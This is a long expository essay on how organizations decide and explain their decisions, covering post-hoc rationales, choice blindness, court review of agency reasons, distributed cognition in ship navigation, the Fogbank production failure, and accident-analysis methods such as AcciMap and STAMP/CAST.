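Simulated players who picked at random solved 6.04 problems, more than twice as many as those who followed that sensible-sounding rule. Since the players shared one goal and had nothing to hide, the experiment is good evidence that reasonable individual choices can defeat a common purpose. It doesn't show how problems move between real committees, because the software moved the problems.

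GM's six inquiries into the same switch in five years somewhat resemble the model, although the company's engineers also rejected fixes because of their price, a factor the model leaves out. In such a case, the files show meetings that produced decisions on time, attendance lists that kept changing and a problem that disappeared from one agenda and turned up on another. Managers on two committees might each truthfully say that they approved the item in front of them, understood that the other committee was handling the problem and then moved to a different job.

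Such confusion helps anyone who wants a problem to stay unresolved, so it matters why the problem moved. A holiday or a reorganization suggests chance, whereas an email asking to postpone the item until a known objector is away suggests a plan. A single postponement is rarely conclusive, but a pattern across fifty agendas may be. Bendor and Shotts (2012) modeled such organizations in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*. In their models, events look chaotic in the short run, but the longer pattern depends on what people want, what they pay attention to and how often they make mistakes.

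## Do the reasons in the record explain the decision?

An investigator who looks for a pattern across fifty agendas depends on what people chose to write in them, and those people were seldom writing for an investigator. They may have wanted to get a bill paid, satisfy an inspector or protect themselves. Someone may also have written the official reasons after the real decision was made.

### Records that serve the people who keep them

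The sociologist Harold Garfinkel tried to find out how a psychiatric clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat. He described the result in a 1967 essay with Egon Bittner on "good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records. Assistants used the clinic's folders to fill in a standard form for each applicant. Nearly every folder listed the applicant's sex, but only about a third listed an occupation or education level. For 20 of the 47 questions about an applicant's dealings with the clinic, at most 30 percent of the folders had an answer.

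Garfinkel concluded that the records were bad only for a researcher. Staff wrote short, vague notes for colleagues who already knew the patients and the routines. If anyone later questioned a case, staff could use the same notes to show that the clinic and the patient had each done their part. A vague note was better for this than a precise one, because readers could interpret it to fit whatever question had come up.

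Garfinkel observed the gaps in the folders, but he inferred that staff kept records with a future challenge in mind. He also noticed that his own assistants decided what a folder showed by relying on what they knew about how such a clinic ought to work, so their results partly assumed the orderly procedure they had set out to study. An inquiry makes the same mistake if it counts a signature as proof of a review because the rules required a review.

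Similarly, Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* found that the notes nurses considered most useful in their work mostly stayed out of the official medical record.

### Reasons that follow the outcome

Garfinkel also suggested that jurors may settle on a verdict first and only then work out what they must have decided to reach it. The psychologist Karl Weick made this idea central to his theory of *sensemaking*, the process by which people make confusing events understandable. In his account, people act, see what has happened and then pick out the parts of the past that make a coherent story. Because they already know the outcome, the steps that led to it seem more direct than they were.

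Weick liked to use the story of soldiers lost in the snow in the Alps. They found a map, calmed down and marched back to camp, where their lieutenant saw that it was a map of the Pyrenees. The men could have sincerely explained that the map had shown them the way. The story is nearly worthless as evidence, since critics traced Weick's wording to a poem by the Czech writer Miroslav Holub.

Experiments support the idea better. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. The students later tried to recall their estimates. When they believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

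In a 1981 article, Martha Feldman and James March, a co-creator of the garbage can model, drew on earlier case studies to argue that organizations gather a good deal of information that has little bearing on their decisions. Managers collect some of it after they have largely made up their minds. They also ask for reports and then ignore them, and complain that they have too little information when they haven't read what they have.

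Feldman and March partly blamed incentives, because critics will fault a manager more readily for missing a fact than for commissioning an unnecessary report. They also thought that gathering information signals a manager's competence, because people admire reasoned choice. Eight to Late (2012), a management blog, describes the volume of information as becoming a measure of competence. The signaling explanation is an inference, and an unread report may also have been a sensible precaution against surprises. Either way, a thick file is weak evidence that anyone used its contents.

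Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, applied a similar argument to entire organizations. They proposed that organizations adopt safety departments, planning techniques and professional job titles partly because society expects a competent organization to have them. An organization without them looks negligent, whether or not they would help. Economic forecasts can be useful even if nobody reads, understands or believes them, because managers whose plans have failed can point to them to show they were prudent.

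Formal arrangements adopted for this reason often fit the work badly. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations cope by *decoupling* the arrangements from the work, leaving employees to solve practical problems informally and avoiding close inspection. Hospitals, for example, would count treatments and avoid data on cures. They did not regard this as fraud, since people who trust one another to do their jobs may well do them better.

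Meyer and Rowan's article presents no new data. It relies on earlier research that found a gap between rules and practice. It also offers propositions for others to test, for example by checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include economic forecasts. Meyer and Rowan thought car makers were less protected than schools, because customers and governments can inspect each car. At GM and NASA, engineers used much of the analysis in their files, even when they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

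### Does "the decision" exist?

Mintzberg and Waters (1990), in *Does Decision Get in the Way?*, questioned whether there is always a decision for an organization's stated reasons to explain. They argued that "decision" is a construct that observers often supply to account for a stream of actions. A researcher sees that a company has done something, supposes that somebody must have decided to do it, and looks for the moment of decision.

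Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, define a decision as a commitment to action and point out that an organization can act without one. They quote a General Motors executive who said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." He explained that someone usually summarized where the discussion was heading, and the others nodded or stated their conditions. He said this more than thirty years before Mary Barra described the "GM nod".

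They also repeat a story, which is hearsay, that another large car maker hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to introduce a major new model. Possibly nobody had. One person could plausibly have made a clay model of a speculative design, another could have worked out what it would require of the engineers, and thousands of smaller choices about bumpers and assembly lines could have followed.

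Minutes can make a decision process look tidier than it was. A company's records may show its board deciding to build a factory when the owner had made up her mind six months earlier, on a visit to the site. Langley and her co-authors suspect that researchers have favoured studying decisions such as buying a computer because these leave written records.

The journal *Organization Studies* published two replies to Mintzberg and Waters. Andrew Pettigrew, who had spent years studying change at the chemical company ICI, was sympathetic to their doubts about isolating single decisions. He preferred to study long processes of change, in which people's choices still had a place. Richard Butler defended research on decisions. He had helped trace 150 decisions in 30 British organizations, which suggests that managers can often identify a decision. A sceptic could answer that managers will name a decision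 if a researcher asks about one.

*From Decision to Action in Organizations* takes a middle position by treating decision-making as a "social representation", a shared idea of how organizations work. People who believe that managers decide things call meetings, ask for approval and wait for an answer. The idea therefore shapes their behaviour, even where it describes that behaviour poorly.

The strongest version of the claim is hard to accept when applied to organizations with formal powers. GM's recall process depended on a vote by three vice presidents, so that vote mattered whatever they had privately settled beforehand. But Mintzberg and Waters seem right about cases like NASA's gradual acceptance of O-ring damage. If an investigator keeps asking who decided in such a case, witnesses may eventually name someone who only wrote the minutes.

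### What witnesses can know about their own reasons

Even an honest witness with a good memory can be wrong about why she acted. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and added small experiments. In the best known, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied it had any effect.

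In another experiment, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some versions made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect.

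Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own behaviour often name a plausible cause, as an outsider would. Similarly, a language model's explanation of how it worked out a sum may give the schoolbook method when the model used a different one. On this view, people are right about their reasons when the real cause happens to be obvious.

The experiments have weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although the two were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. The stockings were identical, so no reason based on quality could have been correct. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes people supposedly could not report. A reanalysis of a related experiment, using more suitable statistics, found clear evidence that participants had some access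 to their mental processes.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the causes of a choice, not whether they can observe themselves making it. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it is little help to an inquiry, which is usually meant to find the causes.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which people explained choices they had not made. Each of 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face from each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it.

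Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Even counting the swaps they first reported in interviews afterwards, they detected no more than 26 percent. They noticed more when they could look for as long as they liked, but choosing between less similar faces made no significant difference.

Raters who did not know which choices were real found the explanations for swapped faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants cited a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn, so participants sometimes still gave their real reasons after a swap. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*. They later found it in tests with jams and teas, where tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

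Participants might have noticed the trick and been too embarrassed to mention it, but Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) also reports that many people miss such swaps even when experimenters account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

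How an interviewer asks may matter more. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but first helped some participants carefully recall how they had chosen. These participants detected about 80 percent of the swaps, while the others detected about a third. In 2023, Adam Morris and colleagues found that people choosing between options with several attributes could often report fairly accurately how much each attribute had affected their choice.

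An engineer who argued about a design for months probably knows more about her reasons than someone who has just picked a face. But in Johansson and Hall's results, detail and confidence, which people commonly use to judge testimony, did not separate true explanations from false ones, so an investigator should not rely on them.

### How courts treat reasons that arrive late

American courts face this problem when they review decisions by government agencies. They usually focus on the reasons the agency gave when it acted and avoid asking what officials were really thinking.

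In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave when it issued the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let managers of a utility company benefit fully from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing, citing earlier court rulings about managers' duties. The Court found that those rulings did not support the order, and it refused to uphold the order on other grounds that the Commission offered later. The Commission then reached the same result with new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The rule had made the Commission take responsibility for its reasons, but it could not establish that those reasons had produced the decision.

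Sometimes an agency gives no reasons. In 1969 Transportation Secretary John Volpe approved a highway through Overton Park in Memphis without explaining why, although the law allowed it only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. When residents sued, the government produced sworn statements defending the choice. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected these as after-the-fact rationalizations. It told the trial judge to examine the material Volpe had when he decided, and allowed the judge to question officials if that was not enough. If officials had made formal findings, a challenger would need strong evidence of bad faith before the judge could question them.

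After a long hearing, the judge concluded that Volpe had not properly made the finding the law required. Volpe reconsidered and did not approve the route, and the highway never went through the park.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a reason that was on record before the decision. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the next census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since shortly after he took office a year earlier, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department wrote its letter only after Ross had spoken to the attorney general.

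The Supreme Court found, by five votes to four, that the explanation seemed "contrived" and sent the matter back, and the government dropped the question. The Court objected that the voting-rights explanation did not match what the documents showed. It did not object to Ross having unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and it accepted that the evidence could have justified the question. Justice Clarence Thomas protested that the Court had never before overturned an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

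These rules encourage agencies to write careful explanations early, but an official who has already made up his mind can also write one early. The rules do not apply to companies like GM and Boeing, which seldom have to explain their decisions to a court unless they are sued or prosecuted.

### Rationales that come first

Organizations do sometimes decide the way their files describe. Cabantous and Gond (2011) argue in *Rational Decision-Making as Performative Praxis* that rational choice theory can become true of an organization through the activities its members build around the theory. If a committee has to score every proposal with a fixed formula and fund the highest-scoring ones, the formula explains much of what the committee funds.

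Medical research offers evidence that written commitments can change results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute before and after 2000, when researchers began having to register their main outcome in advance. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Other changes in research may explain part of the drop, but we would expect a drop if researchers had previously been able to choose the outcome after seeing the data.

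Thiokol's 1984 limit on O-ring erosion gave NASA a rationale that later flights could prove wrong. When one did, Mulloy blamed the old leak check. That explanation may have been sincere, but he found it after the flight had proved the limit wrong, and it allowed the flights to continue.

A stated reason can also constrain people who never believed it. A housing office that falsely cites a shortage of flats when it refuses one family will find it awkward to give a flat to the next family in line. If the office keeps up the pretence, the stated reason starts to explain its later decisions.

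### Testing a stated reason

Timing is usually the easiest thing to check. What matters is when people committed to an action, which may be well before the minutes or the announcement. Drafts, purchase orders and requests to colleagues can reveal that date. In the census case, Ross's efforts to add the question began months before the Justice Department's letter. Timing alone doesn't show whether an explanation is honest, though, because people may prepare an excuse early or try only later to put their unspoken reasons into words.

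Rejected options are also informative, especially if the record explains what was wrong with them. The objections to price in GM's committee papers make it plausible that price mattered. But the papers did not list an airbag recall as an option, so they cannot explain why GM failed to order one. An investigator should also ask whether anybody wanted the rejected options, because it is easy to add two hopeless alternatives to a paper that recommends a third.

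The most demanding test is whether the stated reason predicts other decisions. GM's view that the Cobalt's stalls were not a safety problem does badly on this test, because the company had earlier recalled SUVs for stalling.

Suppose a company with twelve plants says it closes any whose costs are more than 10 percent above average. Five plants are over that limit, but the company has closed only one of them, along with one plant under the limit. The stated rule correctly predicts the outcome for seven of the twelve plants. Someone who guessed that every plant would stay open would be right about ten.

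The investigator then notices that only the two closed plants had expired leases. The lease explanation fits all twelve cases, but she found it after seeing which plants had closed. Before relying on it, she should write down which plants it predicts will close next.

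## Where is an organization's knowledge when no member holds it?

Asking people to explain what they did only helps if somebody knows the explanation. Some organizations do skilled work every day that no employee could fully describe, because the skill depends on how several people and their equipment work together. *Distributed cognition* is remembering, calculating or deciding that people and tools do together and none does alone. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins popularized the idea with his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*, based on his study of navigation on a US Navy helicopter carrier. He argues that a group can have cognitive properties that differ from those of its members.

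### One position fix

On the open sea, one person usually does all the navigation. Hutchins explains that when a ship enters or leaves port, there may be more to calculate than any individual can manage, so a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe a team of up to ten people who usually work out the ship's position every three minutes.

A crew member stands on each side of the ship with an alidade, a sighting device that shows a landmark's *bearing*, or direction in degrees clockwise from north. The ship's gyrocompass sets north on the alidade's scale. When a colleague signals over the intercom, the two observers take the bearings of three landmarks and report them to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter uses a protractor-like tool called a hoey to draw each bearing as a line on the chart. Meanwhile, another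 crew member measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise.

A bearing tells the plotter that the ship is somewhere on a particular line through the landmark. If a lighthouse is due north, the ship is on the north–south line through the lighthouse. If a tower is due east, the ship is also on the east–west line through the tower, so it must be where the two lines cross. For less convenient angles, the ship's position is the solution to two equations, one for each landmark:

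(a − x) cos θ = (b − y) sin θ

In each equation, x and y are the ship's distances east and north of some fixed point, a and b are the landmark's, and θ is the bearing. Nobody on the bridge has to solve these equations, because the plotter can draw two straight lines and see where they cross.

The third line is a check, because perfect bearings would meet at one point. In practice, the lines usually form a small triangle. If a landmark is one nautical mile away, an error of one degree shifts its line by about 32 metres. A large triangle therefore suggests that somebody misread, misheard or misdrew a number, though it does not show who.

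The team also relies on people who are not aboard. The sociologist Bruno Latour, in a review of the book, complains that Hutchins sometimes treats matching the chart to the landscape as a direct comparison. Engineers and cartographers had put landmarks on the headland outside San Diego so that sailors could use them with the chart.

When a ship's crew takes a routine fix, an observer only needs to recognize a landmark, read a scale and report the number without talking over anyone. Senior crew members may understand everybody's job, but nobody is aware of everything happening at a given moment. Although the process is distributed across the crew, the people on the bridge can know the result because the navigator can look at the chart and say where the ship is.

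### When the gyrocompass failed

As the ship was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass. The observers could still measure a landmark's direction relative to the ship's bow, but somebody now had to convert each reading into a true bearing:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

The compass heading is the direction of the bow as shown by the magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the effect of the ship's metal on the compass, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic north and true north at the ship's location. With invented numbers, a relative bearing of 80°, a compass heading of 325°, a deviation of 2° and a variation of 14° add up to 421°. Subtracting a full circle, 360°, gives a true bearing of 61°.

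Each conversion takes three additions, so three landmarks take nine. But the last three numbers are the same for every landmark as long as the ship holds its heading. A team that adds them once, to get 341, and then adds 341 to each relative bearing needs only five additions. Several people can also share the additions in many ways.

Hutchins (1991) reports in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that the crew tried various arrangements rather chaotically before settling into a stable one that looked like something a good designer might have produced. The crew thought consciously about some parts of it, but not about how to divide the mental work. Each person adapted to what seemed a small problem at his own post, and the adaptations came to fit together.

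For example, a busy plotter might ask the recorder to add two of the numbers before reading them out. If that saves time, the recorder may do it again at the next fix, and it could soon become the recorder's job, although neither of them has proposed a new system.

Hutchins concludes that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself before it was discovered by any of the participants," though he accepts that the participants may have learned it afterwards. An investigator who interviewed them a week later might therefore have heard them honestly describe the solution as a sensible plan, even though nobody had planned it.

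Hutchins could avoid this mistake because he had video and sound recordings, the task was small (a few people adding four numbers), and he knew the correct arithmetic. He could therefore compare what each person said and did with what the calculation required. His webpage *Robust Embodied Navigation* describes how he later digitized the videos to test whether the team adapted well partly because of how navigators use their bodies.

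The ship's records would have helped much less. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of the navigation study, the team kept no explicit record of who carried out which task. Some readings stayed on an instrument only until the next reading replaced them. An investigator with only the chart could have seen where the ship went, but not who made the calculations.

This is still one episode on one ship, and the recordings cannot rule out that a sailor noticed the pattern early and said nothing. But they are far better evidence than most inquiries have. Nobody filmed GM's committees, and there was no agreed calculation for checking each step of their reasoning.

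### Flight decks and routines

In 1993 Karl Weick, the sensemaking theorist, and Karlene Roberts described something similar on the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets in quick succession in a small, crowded space but rarely have serious accidents. They attributed this to what they called *collective mind*, a pattern in which people carefully fit their actions to everyone else's. A newcomer who learns only his own task may perform it correctly and still make the deck more dangerous.

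They located this "mind" in the pattern of activity and did not claim that the crew had a separate consciousness. A close-knit group could therefore have little of it while near-strangers had a lot. It is hard to measure. After an accident, observers can easily assume that people had stopped paying attention to one another, so a fair test needs signs of inattention that observers can identify beforehand.

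Routines can preserve such patterns long after everyone has forgotten how they began. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that organizations remember largely by doing, so a company's files contain only part of what it can do.

Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan tested this idea on a small scale in 1994. Pairs of people played many hands of a card game that required them to cooperate. They became faster and began repeating sequences of moves, sometimes even when a shorter sequence would have worked. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that the players had stored the routine as a skill, much as people remember how to ride a bicycle.

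MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* describes such unspoken routines as a form of organizational memory that changes slowly. They can still disappear quickly if an organization stops doing the work.

### The material nobody could remake

In the 1980s a government plant in Tennessee made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76 nuclear warhead. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found that few records of the process existed and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

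NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to open a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant until then and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA moved money from the pilot work to other weapons. It also dropped the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred Fogbank and partly because NNSA was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its review of another warhead programme, NNSA said the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

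In March 2007, NNSA found problems with its final batches. An emergency effort, "Code Blue," failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby.

Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the chemistry in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The original material had contained an impurity that subtly changed its structure, and a later production step depended on that change. Nobody had documented this dependence because nobody knew about it. The new purification process removed more of the impurity and made the product worse. The investigators then worked out how much impurity the material needed, added it deliberately and monitored the level.

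GAO blames the delay on NNSA's failure to carry out its own plan. This is compatible with the chemical explanation, since more time in either plant would have given engineers more chances to find the cause. When NNSA resumed work in the pilot plant in 2004, its staff did learn that certain techniques strongly affected quality.

People who later discussed Fogbank often had a position to defend. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA described its difficulties as normal for any new production of a complex material. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that others had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for new warheads. The group, which favours eventual disarmament, uses the recovery to argue that existing programmes are enough.

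*Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016), which retells the case for software developers, describes the documentation as lost or incomplete. Better records would have helped with much of the process, but probably not with the impurity. Even complete instructions would have left out a condition their writers didn't know about, unless they happened to specify the exact source and purity of every ingredient.

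It is therefore debatable whether the old organization knew how to make Fogbank. Its workers could make it, and their successors at first could not. But part of the workers' success seems closer to luck than to knowledge, because it came from an imperfect purification step, and they would not have known what to correct if a supplier had started delivering purer ingredients. At GM, engineers could connect the stalls with the airbag failures by combining facts that people already had, but no employee had the missing fact about Fogbank, so engineers had to discover it by investigating the material.

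### Is "the organization knows" only shorthand?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that an organization knows anything. To the sceptic, one sailor knows a bearing, another knows how to plot it, and "the team knows where the ship is" is a convenient way to summarize what each of them knows. The philosopher Ronald Giere took a similar position on Hutchins's work. He accepted that people and instruments can compute a result together, but thought that only the people could know it.

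Latour goes too far in the opposite direction when he reads Hutchins as showing that cognition "has nothing to do with minds nor with individuals". Somebody still has to recognize the lighthouse, and Keller and Bazerman note that Hutchins does not deny that people have representations in their heads.

The sceptic is probably right that the bridge contains only people, tools and the relations between them. But a list of what each person knows leaves out the relations. Suppose somebody crosses two wires in the intercom, and the observers' reports reach the engine room instead of the recorder. Every sailor knows as much about navigation as before, but the team can no longer work out the ship's position. If the sceptic adds the wiring and the order of work to the list, the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "knows". That disagreement has practical consequences when lawyers ask whether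 a company knew something that each of its employees knew only in part.

### Keeping the instructions and losing the skill

The distributed account predicts that new staff will sometimes fail even when they learn everything their predecessors can tell them and follow the same instructions. It also predicts that experienced staff will sometimes fail with new equipment. On a simple individual account, an organization's skill consists of what its members know about their own jobs and what its manuals contain, so the new staff should do as well as their predecessors.

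Fogbank fits this prediction but is not a clean test of it, because the organization lost people, records and equipment together. Experiments can change one thing at a time. In 1995 Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote taught people to assemble a radio, training some individually and others in the groups of three they would later work in. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. In a follow-up, people who trained in one group and then worked in another lost the advantage.

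In 2006, Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano found a similar pattern among heart surgeons who worked at more than one hospital. Surgeons' results at a hospital improved as they did more operations there, but operations they did elsewhere brought no comparable improvement. The surgeons were not randomly assigned to hospitals, so this is weaker evidence than the radio experiment.

A more careful individual account can explain both results. Team members learn who is good at what, and a surgeon learns how particular nurses work. This knowledge is in people's heads, even if no manual includes it. The Fogbank impurity is harder to explain this way because nobody had it in mind.

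Spreading knowledge among its members can also make a group more resilient. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* summarizes a 1990 paper in which Hutchins argued that the navigation team can cope well when one part fails, because its members' knowledge overlaps. A senior sailor who understands a junior's job can notice a mistake or take over.

A theory that predicts both resilience and fragility could be made to fit almost any outcome. To test it, a researcher has to say in advance which skills overlap. If two people aboard can plot, losing one should do little harm. But no colleague can take over a function that nobody knows about, such as the impurity's.

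An organization that wants to keep a skill of this kind would do well to save samples of the ingredients and run the old and new processes side by side before dismantling the old equipment. Interviewing its experts before they retire is not enough. By the time NNSA needed Fogbank again, it could make that comparison only in the pilot plant.

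## What can accident-analysis methods explain, and do analysts agree?

Engineers found the missing fact about Fogbank by experimenting on the material. Accident investigators can likewise test a bolt or a sensor, but they can't rerun the meetings that came before a crash. Safety researchers have therefore devised methods that use records and interviews to work out how the parts of an organization combined to cause an accident. Karanikas and Roelen, in *The Concept Towards a Standard Safety Model (STASAM v.0)*, note that hundreds of safety and accident models and methods now exist. Two of the best known are AcciMap and CAST, and researchers have tested whether different people using them reach the same explanation.

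### Why these accidents have no obvious root cause

Investigators traditionally arrange events in a chain and work backwards to a "root cause". Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), objects that such a chain has no natural beginning. An investigator can always ask what came before, so the root cause is just where the investigator stopped. Someone looking for a culprit tends to stop at a person they can blame. In the GM case, an investigator could stop at the engineer who approved the weak switch, the procedure that let him approve it alone, or the earlier choice of a short plunger.

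Investigators also have to choose how to connect the events. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. That entry selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned toward mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for the link between the request and the typing error, all consistent with the undisputed events. They include the pilots' failure to check the entry, a chart that labelled Rozo "R" when the computer needed the full name, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases.

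Some accidents happen without anything breaking. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers were told that the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. The flow therefore stayed low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, because every part had worked as specified.

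A chain of events also can't easily include things that did not happen. At GM, the people who knew about the stalls and the people who knew about the airbags failed for years to share what they knew, and that failure can't be dated to a particular day.

### Drifting toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen proposed in 1997 that investigators should study the pressures on people's work and pay less attention to single errors. He pictured an organization's way of working as a point that moves inside three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to stay away from the second. Both pressures tend to move work toward the third.

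People notice saved money and effort right away, but they may see no sign that a safety margin is shrinking. In Leveson's account of the theory, the movement toward smaller margins is a search for efficiency rather than random, so it should be predictable and perhaps controllable.

Leveson applies the idea to the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the worst industrial accident in history. The plant's managers had already shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. The immediate trigger was that someone left out a small disk while washing a pipe. Leveson argues that something else would have caused an accident if that had not happened. A similar leak the year before had done much less harm.

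In Rasmussen's drift, unlike Vaughan's normalization of deviance, people can approach the boundary of safe operation without seeing any deviation. This also makes Rasmussen's theory hard to test. Investigators often learn where the boundary was only from an accident, and almost any history that ends in an accident can then look like drift. A fair test would pick a warning sign in advance, such as overdue inspections, and include plants that were under the same pressure but had no accident.

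### How to build an AcciMap

Rasmussen developed AcciMap to show on one page how decisions at every level of society contributed to an accident. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) uses it to study the February 2007 derailment at Grayrigg in northern England, which killed one passenger and injured 88 people. The train ran over points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks, after the bars holding them in position had failed. A local maintenance manager had volunteered to inspect the track five days earlier but forgot to check the points.

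An AcciMap has six levels. The facts of the Grayrigg accident fit into them roughly like this:

| Level | Example from Grayrigg |
|---|---|
| Government | Left empty, because the official report had no information on it |
| Regulators and industry bodies | Oversight of Network Rail, the company that runs the track |
| Company management | Network Rail's approach to risk and maintenance |
| Technical and operational management | Local rules on when staff could work on the track |
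| People's actions and physical processes | The missed inspection and the failure of the bars |
| Equipment and surroundings | The design of the points and the short winter days |

The analyst marks every decision, action and consequence in the evidence, along with background conditions that need no further explanation. The analyst then puts each one in a box at the appropriate level and draws an arrow wherever one seems to have influenced another.

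At Grayrigg, one causal path starts with a 2005 change in the rules on access to the track. The new rules, short days and a lack of staff left little time for inspections, so the manager combined a routine inspection with his own supervisory check. He forgot to inspect the points, and nobody noticed their condition before the train arrived. Another path explains why no one corrected his mistake. Nobody at a review meeting the next day noticed it, and staff updated the records to show that he had completed the inspection.

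The map clearly shows that the causes were spread over several levels, but it is less good at showing what people did not know. As Karanikas and Roelen point out, it has no channels for feedback, so a reader can see what a manager decided but not which reports should have reached him first.

### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) centres on feedback. It treats safety as something that people and machines have to keep controlling, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. A thermostat needs a target temperature, a way to turn the heating on, a thermometer, and some built-in rule about how the heating affects the room.

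In STAMP, a *controller* is any person, organization or device with the job of keeping something else within safe limits, called *safety constraints*. The controller enforces these limits through *control actions* and learns about the results through *feedback*. It chooses its actions using a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls. If the picture is wrong, even a careful controller can choose a dangerous action.

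Controllers form a hierarchy. A legislature controls a regulator through laws and budgets, the regulator controls manufacturers through standards and certificates, and so on down to the pilot and the software. Each controller sends orders to the level below and gets reports back. After an accident, the analyst looks for missing or unenforced constraints and for feedback that was absent, wrong or late.

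CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a procedure for analyzing accidents. The analyst identifies the hazard and the constraints that should have contained it, diagrams the controllers that existed at the time, and lists the events just before the loss. The analyst then works upwards from the physical equipment, asking what each controller was responsible for, what it did that was unsafe, and why. Finally, the analyst examines communication between controllers and changes over time, and makes recommendations. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), people have used CAST to study events as different as the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

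### One loop: the FAA and MCAS

The FAA's certification of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down, can be drawn as one of these loops:

| Part of the loop | In the certification of MCAS |
|---|---|
| Controller | The FAA |
| What it controls | Boeing's design |
| Safety constraint | One false sensor reading must not be able to cause a crash |
| Control actions | Review a document or delegate it, demand changes, grant or refuse the certificate |
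| Feedback | Certification plans, safety assessments, briefings and test flights |
| Picture of the process | What FAA reviewers believed MCAS could do |

This picture of MCAS was accurate at first, when the system was weak and a single false reading in level flight could not set it off. A reviewer with this picture could reasonably treat MCAS as a minor addition and spend scarce time on something else.

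Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016 but did not update the certification papers, so anyone who relied on them had an outdated description of the system. The FAA then delegated approval of the stabilizer analysis to Boeing and certified the aircraft. Both actions would have been sensible if the aircraft had matched the papers.

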